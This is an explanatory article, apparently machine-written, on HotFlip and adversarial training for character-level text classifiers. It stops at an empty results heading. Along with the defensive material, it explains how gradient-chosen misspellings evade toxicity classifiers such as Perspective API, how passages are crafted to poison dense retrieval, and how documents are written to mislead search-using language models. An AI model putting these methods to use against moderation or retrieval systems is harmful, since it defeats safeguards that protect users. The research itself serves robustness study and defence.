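# Adversarial training with gradient-selected character flips in text models

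## Character-level models, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training with gradient-selected character flips makes text models harder to fool with small spelling changes. A character flip replaces one character in a text with another. During training, an attack searches for the flips that would most increase the model's current loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, and the model then learns from the altered texts with their original labels. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) made this search fast enough to repeat throughout training by using the gradient of the loss to estimate which flips would raise it most, without running the model on every candidate text.

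How well this training protects a model depends a good deal on who attacks it afterward and what counts as a successful attack. Most of the direct experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used small networks of a kind that needs some explanation today.

### How a character-level model reads text

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) used an alphabet of 70 characters and represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of 70 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. The network took up to 1,014 characters, so its input was a 70 by 1,014 grid of zeros and ones. Flipping an "a" to a "b" changes only two entries in this grid, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. HotFlip takes its gradient with respect to the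 grid's entries.

Other models compress the one-hot vectors before doing anything else. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, in effect multiplied each one by a learned matrix, which amounts to picking out one of its columns. That column is the character's embedding, 15 numbers long in their models. Next come the convolutions. A filter of width $w$ slides along a word and computes, at each position $i$,

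$$f[i] = \tanh\big(\langle C[i : i+w-1],\, H\rangle + b\big)$$

where $C$ holds the embeddings of the word's characters, $H$ the filter's learned weights and $b$ a constant. The network keeps only the largest value of $f$ over the word. A filter of width three therefore works as a detector for some three-letter pattern, wherever in the word it occurs. Hundreds of filters of different widths together give the word its vector. A so-called highway layer mixes their outputs, and an LSTM (a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one word to the next) processes the word vectors in order.

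Kim and colleagues built this network to predict the next word. Ebrahimi and colleagues turned it into a classifier by adding one dense layer after the last recurrent state. Their version has 25-dimensional embeddings, 1,000 filters of width six and a two-layer LSTM with 500 units. Some character models have no recurrent part. Zhang and colleagues stacked six convolutional layers and three dense ones. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a single convolutional layer, an average over positions and one to three dense layers.

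Zhang and colleagues listed as an advantage of character-level models that they might learn misspellings naturally. But whereas a word-level model maps every unknown string to the same "unknown" marker, a character-level model computes a new vector for any string, and that vector can be close to the wrong word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in their classifier's representation were "moral", "morals" and "coral", and "local" was not among the top five.

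Most current language models read subword tokens instead. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, so the model has no direct access to its letters. A flip typically makes the tokenizer cut the word differently, and the model then receives different tokens. Subword tokens give little protection against such changes. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) replaced one letter in each word of German texts with a letter from a neighbouring key. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100, fell from 34.22 to 0.61 for a subword translation model and from 34.79 to 6.40 for a character-based one. Both translations were close to useless, though the comparison between the models is rough because they had different training data.

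Character-level reading continues today mainly in research on byte-level models, which read the raw bytes of a text file (for plain English, one byte per character). *Breaking the Token Ceiling* traces a line of such models from CANINE and ByT5 to BLT, H-Net and EvaByte, and compares a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens with a byte vocabulary of 260 entries. Byte sequences are longer than token sequences. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) estimates that an English sentence of 200 tokens becomes about 1,000 bytes. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword Transformers of 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On CUTE, a test of word manipulation, the byte model with 1 billion parameters scored 99.56% and the subword model 76.44%. The byte models also predicted text better at equal parameter count, but the subword models predicted it better at equal training compute.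 These prediction results deserve some caution because they are measured in bits per byte. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show that this measure favours some tokenizers over others even when the models have learned nothing.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err. Ebrahimi and colleagues give two examples from AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. One item reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Their classifier correctly assigned it to World with 57% confidence, but changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier assign it to Science/Technology with 95% confidence. In the other item, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved the prediction from World at 75% to Business at 94%.

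The correct label should stay the same after a flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a flip only if the resulting string was not itself a word in the vocabulary, which rules out turning "hot" into "not". They also asked crowd workers to classify 600 news items, half of them altered to fool the model. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack can at most submit texts and observe the output. HotFlip is a white-box attack, so it needs access that a real attacker may not have. This is not a problem for adversarial training, because whoever trains the model already has its gradients.

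### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training texts small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into a form that most later work has adopted, text included:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

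Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $S(x)$ the set of permitted edits of $x$, including $x$ itself. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted edit with the highest loss under the current model. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make this highest loss small. In practice the two alternate. The attack alters each training text, and a normal training step then uses the altered version. The attack used during training is called the inner adversary.

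If the true inner maximum of the loss is small enough for a given text, no permitted edit can fool the model on that text. This guarantee is the main attraction of the formulation, but it holds only if the inner adversary finds that maximum.

For images, there is decent evidence that gradient methods find perturbations close to the worst case. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attack can take a small step along the gradient, recompute the gradient and repeat. Mądry and colleagues restarted such an attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They could not exclude an isolated point with a much higher loss, but concluded that gradient-based attacks would struggle to find one.

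Text has no small steps. As Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, point out, one-hot vectors admit no infinitesimal change: a character is an "a" or it is a "b". The gradient describes the loss in the immediate neighbourhood of the current text, and that neighbourhood contains no other text. One could instead try all the edits, since there are finitely many, but the count explodes. With $n$ characters, an alphabet of $|V|$ and at most $r$ flips, the number of altered texts is

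$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \binom{n}{k}\,(|V|-1)^k$$

A 100-character text written with a set of 70 characters has 6,900 variants with one flip, about 24 million with up to two and about 53 billion with up to three. Adversarial training would have to repeat the search through these variants for every text on every pass through the data, because the worst edit changes as the model's parameters change.

### Measures of robustness

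Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. The robustness measures are all based on an edit budget, the largest number of character edits an attacker may make. If insertions and deletions count as well as flips, the usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The distance from "noise" to "noide" is one, but the distance from "noise" to "nosie" is two, even though swapping adjacent letters is a single typing mistake.

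An attacker's strength depends on which character changes are allowed as well as how many. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attacker change up to 10% of a text's characters, each to any other character, subject to the vocabulary rule. Huang and colleagues allowed at most three flips in most experiments, and each letter could change to only one other, from an adjacent key. Three flips with this restriction are a far weaker threat than three under Ebrahimi's rule, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

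Given a budget and a rule, the success rate of an attack is the share of originally correct predictions that it turns wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after a named attack has tried to change the prediction. The two are easy to convert, provided texts that were wrong from the start stay wrong. With a clean accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 80%, accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. (Some success rates carry an extra condition: in one of their experiments Ebrahimi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave its wrong answer with a set minimum of confidence.)

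Exhaustive accuracy is stricter. It is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly under every permitted edit, and measuring it requires trying them all. Huang and colleagues, who call it oracle accuracy, illustrate it with the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times", which has 26 letters. With one alternative per letter, there are 26 ways to flip one letter, 325 ways to flip two and 2,600 ways to flip three. The sentence counts as robust only if the prediction stays correct under all 2,951 combinations. The longest text in the same test set has more than 1.4 million combinations, so exhaustive accuracy is available only when the rules are narrow and allow few edits.

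The measures stand in a fixed order. Whatever text $A(x)$ an attack returns, it is one of the permitted edits, and so

$$L(\theta, A(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

An attack thus yields a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on exhaustive accuracy, provided the attack keeps to the same permitted edits, because a text that survives the attack may still be misclassified after an edit that the attack missed. A weak attack gives a loose bound, so high accuracy under attack can reflect either a robust model or a poor attack. Huang and colleagues measured gaps between accuracy under attack and exhaustive accuracy that were in some cases very large. Running several attacks, and counting a text as robust only if it survives all of them, tightens the bound but can still overestimate exhaustive accuracy.

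With more than two classes, the edit with the highest loss may not change the prediction, even when another edit would. Suppose one edit lowers the correct topic's probability to 40% and leaves three other topics at 20% each, so the prediction is still correct. A different edit leaves the correct topic at 45% but raises one other topic to 50%. The second edit causes an error even though its loss is lower.

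Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. Zhang and colleagues built the standard version of AG News from the titles and descriptions of articles in the four largest categories: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains short passages from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The TED talks corpus pairs transcripts in French, German and Czech with English translations.

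| Dataset | Task | Training | Development | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 4 topics | 120,000 | none supplied | 7,600 |
| SST | 2 sentiments | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| TED, French | translation into English | 235,000 | 2,500 | 800 |
| TED, German | translation into English | 210,000 | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| TED, Czech | translation into English | 122,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

### Two other sources of training examples

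Gradient-selected flips have two obvious competitors, and their value depends on whether they beat them.

Random character noise is one way to perturb training text. It needs no gradient or access to the model, and one can prepare the data in advance. Belinkov and Bisk swapped neighbouring letters, shuffled either the inner letters of words or all of them, and replaced letters with ones from adjacent keys. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then trained translation models on the noisy text. Training on one type of noise gave only narrow protection. A French model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.88 BLEU on typos but 1.08 on fully shuffled words. Training on a mixture of noise types gave decent scores on every type in the mixture.

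The other is noise on the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues left the text alone and shifted its word vectors by

$$r = -\epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\theta)$$

where $s$ is the sequence of embeddings and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift. Embeddings are continuous, so the small steps that text lacks are available again, and one backward pass finds the direction. Random noise of the same size does much less, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For a film review of average length in their data, with 239 words and 256 numbers per word, the first-order effect of a random shift is typically about 250 times smaller than that of the adversarial one.

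However, the shifted vectors don't correspond to any word that anyone could type. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method as a regulariser to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and explicitly not as a defence against attackers. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to character embeddings to compare it with their own training method, which also uses the gradient, but to choose edits that an attacker could make.

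## How a gradient scores every possible character flip

HotFlip uses the slope of the loss at the original text to predict the effect of a character flip, without running the model on the altered text. In a real text, every entry of the one-hot grid is 0 or 1, but the network's first layer only multiplies these entries by weights and adds up the results, so it could also process a position holding 0.9 of an "a" and 0.1 of a "b". The loss therefore has a partial derivative with respect to every entry, including those that are currently 0. The derivative for "b" at some position is the rate at which the loss would change if one mixed a little "b" into that position. A single backward pass, the computation that finds gradients during ordinary training, gives these rates for all positions and characters at once.

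### The first-order estimate

Let $x$ be the grid for a text and $L(x)$ its loss, with the model's parameters and the correct label fixed. Write $x_i^{(a)}$ for the entry of character $a$ at position $i$. Flipping position $i$ from $a$ to $b$ adds a vector $v$ to the grid, which is −1 at $x_i^{(a)}$, +1 at $x_i^{(b)}$ and 0 everywhere else. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss of the new text by following the slope at the old one:

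$$L(x+v) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot v$$

Only two terms of the dot product are nonzero, which leaves

$$L(x+v) - L(x) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The gradient at the current text gives a first-order estimate of how much each character flip would change the loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues compute this estimate for every position and every replacement character and look for the largest value. The estimate can be well off because a derivative describes very small changes, while a flip moves the new character's entry in the one-hot input all the way from 0 to 1.

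Suppose the alphabet has only the letters a, b, c and t, and the text is "cat" followed by one blank slot. The table shows invented gradients for each slot, with the resulting estimates for flips of the three letters in brackets.

| Slot | a | b | c | t | blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, now "c" | 0.2 (+0.3) | 0.5 (+0.6) | −0.1 | 0.3 (+0.4) | 0.0 |
| 2, now "a" | −0.4 | 0.1 (+0.5) | 0.6 (+1.0) | 0.2 (+0.6) | 0.1 |
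| 3, now "t" | 0.1 (−0.3) | 0.9 (+0.5) | 0.3 (−0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4, now blank | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The best of the nine flips turns "cat" into "cct", with a predicted rise in loss of 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. The largest gradient is for "b" in slot 3, but flipping "t" to "b" scores only 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 because it also removes a "t", whose gradient is 0.4. Two of the flips have negative scores, which means they should improve the model's prediction. HotFlip's rule against producing vocabulary words would exclude "bat" and "cab", whatever their scores.

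In models with character embeddings, the backward pass reaches the embeddings before it reaches the one-hot vectors. Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, his dissertation, shows that one more application of the chain rule bridges the gap. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two characters and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the estimate becomes

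$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

A flip scores high when the change from the old character's embedding to the new one is in a direction that increases the loss. A flip between characters with nearly identical embeddings scores close to zero.

The embedding form is still used, mainly with subword tokens instead of characters. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find token replacements that make a model's output less useful for training a copy of that model. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses it to write documents that mislead language models with access to a search index. At a fixed position, the term $e_a\cdot g_i$ is the same for every candidate, so *CamoDocs* drops it and ranks tokens by $e_b\cdot g_i$. HotFlip can't drop the term because it compares flips at different positions.

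### Insertions, deletions and swaps

In the model that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, each word has its own row of slots, and unused slots are blank. Inserting a letter moves the later letters of that word one slot to the right, so it amounts to a series of flips. Turning "cat" into "cbat" flips slot 2 from "a" to "b", slot 3 from "t" to "a" and slot 4 from blank to "t". The estimate for the insertion is the sum of the estimates for these flips, 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4.

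For a word with $m$ slots, the general formula for inserting $b$ at slot $i$, which now holds $a$, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{m}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(c_{k-1})}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(c_k)}}\right)$$

where $c_k$ is the character currently in slot $k$. Deletion works the same way with letters moving left, and involves no new character:

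$$\sum_{k=i}^{m-1}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(c_{k+1})}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(c_k)}}\right)$$

Deleting the "a" from "cat" flips slot 2 to "t" and slot 3 to blank, for an estimate of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. (The word boundaries keep these chains short. In a network that reads the text as one unbroken string, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, an insertion near the beginning would shift almost the whole text.)

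A chain of $N$ flips has $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ entries of +1, so its vector has length $\sqrt{2N}$. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the score of an insertion or deletion by this length, because an edit early in a long word could otherwise score high just by summing many terms. In the example, the insertion and the deletion both score 0.4 before normalisation. Afterward, the insertion, which takes three flips, scores 0.4/√6 ≈ 0.16, and the deletion, which takes two, scores 0.4/√4 = 0.20. The flip to "cct" scores 1.0/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the same scale.

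The normalised score estimates how much the loss rises per unit of distance, not how much it rises in total. This could be justified because the linear approximation probably gets worse over longer distances, so long chains deserve some discount. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tried dividing by $\sqrt{2N}$ and by $2N$ and found that both had little impact.

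The translation paper also added a fourth operation, the swap of two neighbouring letters. A swap of $a$ in slot $i$ with $b$ in slot $i+1$ is a pair of flips:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i+1}^{(a)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i+1}^{(b)}}$$

For "cat" to "cta", this gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the attack can treat a common typing mistake as one edit, even though its Levenshtein distance is two.

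### What the estimate saves

In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, each position has 69 alternatives, so trying every flip takes 200 × 69 = 13,800 forward passes. HotFlip estimates the effect of all 13,800 flips from one forward and one backward pass, then searches the table of estimates. Doubling the alphabet would roughly double the number of passes needed to try every flip but would add none to HotFlip. This explains much of the method's appeal for models that read words or tokens. *CamoDocs* (2026) gives the same reason for using it, noting that exact evaluation would take one forward pass per vocabulary entry in every iteration.

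An attack that makes several flips needs much more computation. Suppose it can make up to 20 flips and uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step instead of one. With a beam of 10, the search examines one text at the first step and ten at each of the other 19, for a total of 191. Trying every flip on each of these texts takes about 2.6 million forward passes, while ranking the flips by their gradient estimates takes 191 forward and 191 backward passes.

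The gradient-based search saves less time than these counts suggest. Ebrahimi and colleagues timed both searches on 100 short texts, which averaged 44 characters and used an alphabet of 80. They gave the gradient-based search a beam of 10 and the exact search a beam of 5, since the exact search examines more flips. Both fooled the classifier on every text.

| | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 or more changes |
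| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact loss: share of texts | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Exact loss: time | 10.3 s | 70.2 s | 705 s |
| Gradient: share of texts | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| Gradient: time | 0.11 s | 0.93 s | 2.7 s |

For a single change, the exact search had to test about 3,500 flips and took 94 times as long as the gradient-based search. A plausible reason the factor isn't in the thousands is that a graphics processor can run many forward passes in a batch. According to Ebrahimi, the gradient-based search was about 90 times faster on average. With its beam reduced to 5, it was 400 times faster but failed on a few texts.

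The gradient-based search is fast, but it uses about one extra flip per text because its estimate sometimes misses a flip that would have sufficed alone. That may make it a poor choice for an attacker who wants to change as little as possible. Adversarial training needs new altered texts for every batch, so speed matters much more than one extra flip, and a search that takes ten seconds or more per text is far too slow.

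### Combining several edits

A gradient applies only to the text for which it was computed. Flipping a character changes the gradient, so estimates made before the flip are out of date. Ebrahimi and colleagues used four procedures, which differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient.

The one-shot attack takes the least computation because it computes the gradient only once. In the HotFlip paper, it ranks all flips in the text and makes the top $r$ together. Several of these flips can land in the same word, and the estimates don't account for how they interact. A convolutional filter of width six processes up to six letters together, so the effect of each flip depends on the others.

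For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a one-shot attack that picks the best edit for each word separately. It is faster still because it doesn't sort the scores for the whole text. The attack always uses its full budget of one edit per word, even on words that hardly affect the output. Both one-shot versions were designed for training, where speed matters more than finding the best combination of edits.

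Greedy search makes the edit with the best score, recomputes the gradient on the edited text and repeats. It takes earlier edits into account but can't undo them, so every later step has to build on a poor first flip. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several alternatives at each step. Greedy search is beam search with a beam of one. Both stop when the classifier misclassifies the text or the budget runs out.

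| Procedure | Edits | Gradient computations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-shot over the whole text | top 20 flips at once | 1 |
| One-shot per word | one per word, all at once | 1 |
| Greedy | up to 20, one at a time | up to 20 |
| Beam of 10 | up to 20, one at a time | up to 191 |

Beam search also needs a rule for deciding which partly edited texts to keep. The original HotFlip rule adds up the estimates along the way. If $x_1$ is the text after edit $c_1$ and $x_2$ the text after $c_1$ and $c_2$, and if $\Delta(x, c)$ is the first-order estimate for edit $c$ on text $x$, the score of three edits is

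$$\Delta(x_0, c_1) + \Delta(x_1, c_2) + \Delta(x_2, c_3)$$

This adds up the errors of all three estimates as well. But by the time the search considers $c_3$, it has already run the model on $x_2$ to get the gradient there, so it knows the true loss $L(x_2)$ at no extra cost. The rule in the translation paper uses it:

$$L(x_2) + \Delta(x_2, c_3)$$

Now only the effect of the last edit is estimated. Suppose a text has a loss of 0.2 and there are two candidate first flips (the numbers are again invented). Flip A is estimated to raise the loss by 1.0, but the true loss after it is only 0.5. Flip B is estimated to raise it by 0.6, and the true loss after it is 1.1. The best next flip has an estimated increase of 0.4 after A and 0.5 after B. Summing the two estimates ranks A above B, by 1.4 to 1.1. Adding only the second estimate to the true loss after the first flip ranks B above A, by 1.6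 to 0.9.

The evidence on how much this ranking rule helps is mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that it performed better than summed gradients in their translation work. They had already tried it on the attack in the HotFlip paper, where the success rate was almost identical. Perhaps the classifier was so easy to fool that the choice of rule made little difference.

An attack can also use the estimate only to shortlist replacements. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, studied an attack that plants passages in a document collection so that a search system returns them for many queries. In each round, the attack picks a random token in a 50-token passage, shortlists 100 replacements by their first-order estimates and runs the model on all 100. The best one replaces the token only if it improves the passage's actual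 score.

Generating one such passage took four hours on average, with up to 5,000 rounds, and most of that time was spent computing a separate gradient for every pair of query and passage. Li and colleagues cut the time to 15 minutes by using batch processing and taking the average of the query embeddings as a single target. Averaging loses little because the similarity score is a dot product, so a passage's average similarity to a set of queries equals its similarity to the average query. A single HotFlip estimate takes little compute, but the search around it can still be slow.

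### The attack on an undefended news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the full attack on their AG News classifier before any adversarial training. They kept to the 10% budget and the vocabulary rule, used a beam of 10, and changed at most one character per word, which made the search faster.

The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required the classifier to be at least 0.9 confident in a wrong answer. At that threshold, the attack changed 5.28% of the characters on average. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.1%, or about eight characters in a text of 200. About 30% of the successful examples needed only one or two changes. Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially at high confidence.

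Two controls show that the attack's success depends on the gradient. Making the same number of changes to each text at random succeeded on only 2.7% of texts at 0.5 confidence. To test whether beam search could find harmful edits just by trying many combinations, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same search with random numbers in place of gradients, and its success rate was 6.2%.

The flips tend to fall on words that reveal the topic. In an item about government money for Linux software, correctly labeled Science/Technology, the attack changed "open-source" to "open-sourhe", "Linux" to "Linui", "high-speed" to "high-speeu", "networking" to "networping" and "technology" to "technolowy". A human reader still has little doubt what the item is about, but the classifier processed each changed word as a different word or an unfamiliar one. At the outputs of the convolutional and highway layers,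 HotFlip's changes moved a word's representation much farther than random changes did.

Flips also beat the other operations. Ebrahimi compared them on AG News texts of up to 25 words:

| | Flips | Insertions | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions turned wrong | 99.39% | 82.92% | 79.26% |
| Wrong predictions turned correct | 15.62% | 40.10% | 32.81% |
| Average number of changes | 3.64 | 3.95 | 4.69 |

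Part of the explanation is how much the attacker can choose. For an insertion, the attacker picks one character and its place, and the word's spelling determines all the other flips in the chain. For a deletion, the attacker picks only the place. Deletions also leave much of a word intact. Ebrahimi found that the nearest words to "actr", a deletion from "actor", were "act", "acting", "actress" and "acts", which would rarely change the topic of a news item. The second row of the table shows an odd side effect. An attack that only aims to change the prediction sometimes corrects a mistake, and insertions and deletions did so much more often than flips.

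### Whether readers still see the right topic

An attack that also confuses people would prove little about the model. Even under the vocabulary rule, changing a word can make it unreadable or hide a fact the reader needs.

For a test with crowd workers, Ebrahimi and colleagues altered 300 of 600 news items that the classifier had labeled correctly, and the classifier then mislabeled all 300. The workers' median accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the altered items than on the clean ones. At least three workers labeled each item, and at least one of them chose the right topic for 98.3% of the clean items and 98% of the altered ones.

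The gap was wider on a stricter measure, the share of items that all three workers labeled correctly, which was 7.95 percentage points lower for the altered texts. With 300 items in each half, that difference is roughly two standard errors, so the flips probably do make readers somewhat less accurate. The effect is still tiny compared with that on the classifier, which mislabeled all 300 altered texts.

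Ebrahimi attributes most of the errors to ambiguity in the news items themselves. For each of four altered items, all the workers chose the same wrong topic. One item concerns a trade dispute between the EU and the US, which the workers labeled World although the official label is Business. A few misspellings are unlikely to have caused that error. In another case, the attack did cause the error by changing an item about a PC museum for sale on eBay into one about a "P\museul". With the reference to a computer gone, the workers understandably chose Business over Science/Technology.

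### Distilling the attack into a network

HotFlip searches each text from scratch, so even if a certain flip in a certain word has fooled the model many times, the next search is no faster. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network to imitate the attack, a process called distillation, and tested it on classifiers that detect toxic comments.

They first trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on each of the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the flip's position and new character as the desired output. Each type of search produced between 46,000 and 64,000 examples.

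The attacker network processes the text in both directions with a recurrent layer. One output scores every position for replacement, and the other selects the replacement from 96 characters. At attack time, each flip takes one forward pass, about 12 milliseconds on the hardware of the time, and requires no gradient from any classifier.

Gil and colleagues compared the distilled attackers with the searches they imitate. One of these searches, HotFlip+, uses gradients to discard unpromising flips and then runs the classifier on the rest, much as the retrieval attack does with its shortlists. Gil and colleagues also report results without the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities.

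| Attack on their own classifier | Flips needed | Flips without repeated profanities | Relative time per attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| Distilled from HotFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Distilled from beam of 10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| Distilled from beam of 5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1.7 |
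| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |

The network distilled from HotFlip+ needs about half a flip more than HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10 and is 19 to 39 times faster. Distillation works best with the slowest teacher, since the slow search runs only once, to generate the training data. Beam search seems to matter less than its average in the table implies. On ordinary comments, greedy search needs 2.24 flips and a beam of 10 needs 2.16, so nearly all the benefit comes from the comments full of repeated profanities.

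The distilled attacker needs no access to the model it attacks, so it can also be used for black-box attacks. Gil and colleagues altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, using five flips on average, and submitted them to Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. For 42% of the comments, the label changed from toxic (above 0.7) to uncertain or non-toxic. In one example, from another of the distilled attackers, changing "die" to "dke" in "to be driven away and die" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.32. In a separate check, people judged 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments and 87.6% of altered ones to be toxic.

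This success is somewhat surprising, because HotFlip's examples for news topics hardly transfer between models. When Ebrahimi tested a network of the type Zhang and colleagues designed on texts that had fooled his own classifier, its error rose only from 9.07% to 12.20%, and random flips raised it to 9.63%. Toxicity may be an easier target, since it often depends on one or two offensive words, and misspelling those would cause errors in almost any model. Ebrahimi also describes an earlier attack that lowered a Perspective score from 84% to 20% by writing "idiiot" for "idiot", without using a gradient. Gil and colleagues report no comparison with random or hand-made misspellings on the API, so it is hard to tell how much of the 42% is due to what their network learned from HotFlip.

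A distilled attacker's speed makes it appealing as the inner adversary in adversarial training, but it imitates the attack on one fixed model. During adversarial training the model changes with every step, so flips that worked at the start may soon be harmless. One remedy is to train the attacker and the model together. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) combines a generator of adversarial texts and the classifier in a single network, and replaces the discrete choice of words with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through. The resulting classifier was more robust than one trained on a data set with adversarial examples added.

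*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces a smaller part of the attack, the gradient computation. It keeps the gradient-based choice of perturbation but trains a linear map with an offset to predict the input gradient from a hidden state that the forward pass has already computed. The attack therefore needs no backward pass.

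## Training a news classifier on gradient-selected flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the one-shot attack for training because beam search is too slow to serve as the inner adversary. They had 108,000 AG News training texts after setting aside 10% for development. In their timing test, the gradient-based beam search took about 1.3 seconds per text on average, so altering the whole training set once would take about 39 hours at that speed. They trained for up to 25 passes, which would have meant about 40 days of searching. Running several searches in parallel would cut the time, but AG News texts are several times longer than those in the timing test, which would likely increase it.

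### The training loop

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 news texts with their correct topics.
2. Run the classifier on the batch and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot grids.
3. For each text, score every possible flip by its first-order estimate, and discard flips that would produce a vocabulary word.
4. Make the top-scored flips all at once, enough to change 20% of the characters, and keep the original topic as the label.
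5. Add the altered texts to the batch.
6. Update the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss on the enlarged batch.

The next batch goes through the same steps with the new parameters, so the flips adapt as the classifier learns. During training, flips that raise the loss give a useful example even if they don't change the prediction, whereas the attack at test time has to fool the classifier.

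Because the altered texts join the originals, each step reduces the average

$$\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, A(x), y)\Big]$$

where $B$ is the batch and $A(x)$ is the altered version of $x$. The objective of Mądry and colleagues has only the second kind of term, with the worst permitted edit in place of $A(x)$. Keeping the original texts in the batch probably helps to preserve clean accuracy.

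This training took four to five times as long as ordinary training. Passes through the network account for roughly a threefold increase, because one pass over the 64 original texts scores the flips and a second over all 128 texts updates the parameters. Ranking thousands of flips per text and checking them against the vocabulary presumably takes much of the remaining time.

Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the 20% share of flips by comparing accuracy on the development set, apparently using unaltered texts. If so, they picked the share that was best for ordinary classification, and a different one might have given more protection against attacks.

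They left out insertions and deletions because these take $n$ times as long to generate as flips, where $n$ is the maximum word length. The extra time presumably goes into summing the terms for every later slot in the word. This looks avoidable, since the sum for one slot is the sum for the next slot plus one more pair of terms, and a running total from the end of the word would give all the sums in a single sweep. Insertions have a more basic problem in a one-shot attack, because each one moves the later letters of its word and the estimates for other edits in that word no longer refer to the right slots.

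### What the training achieved

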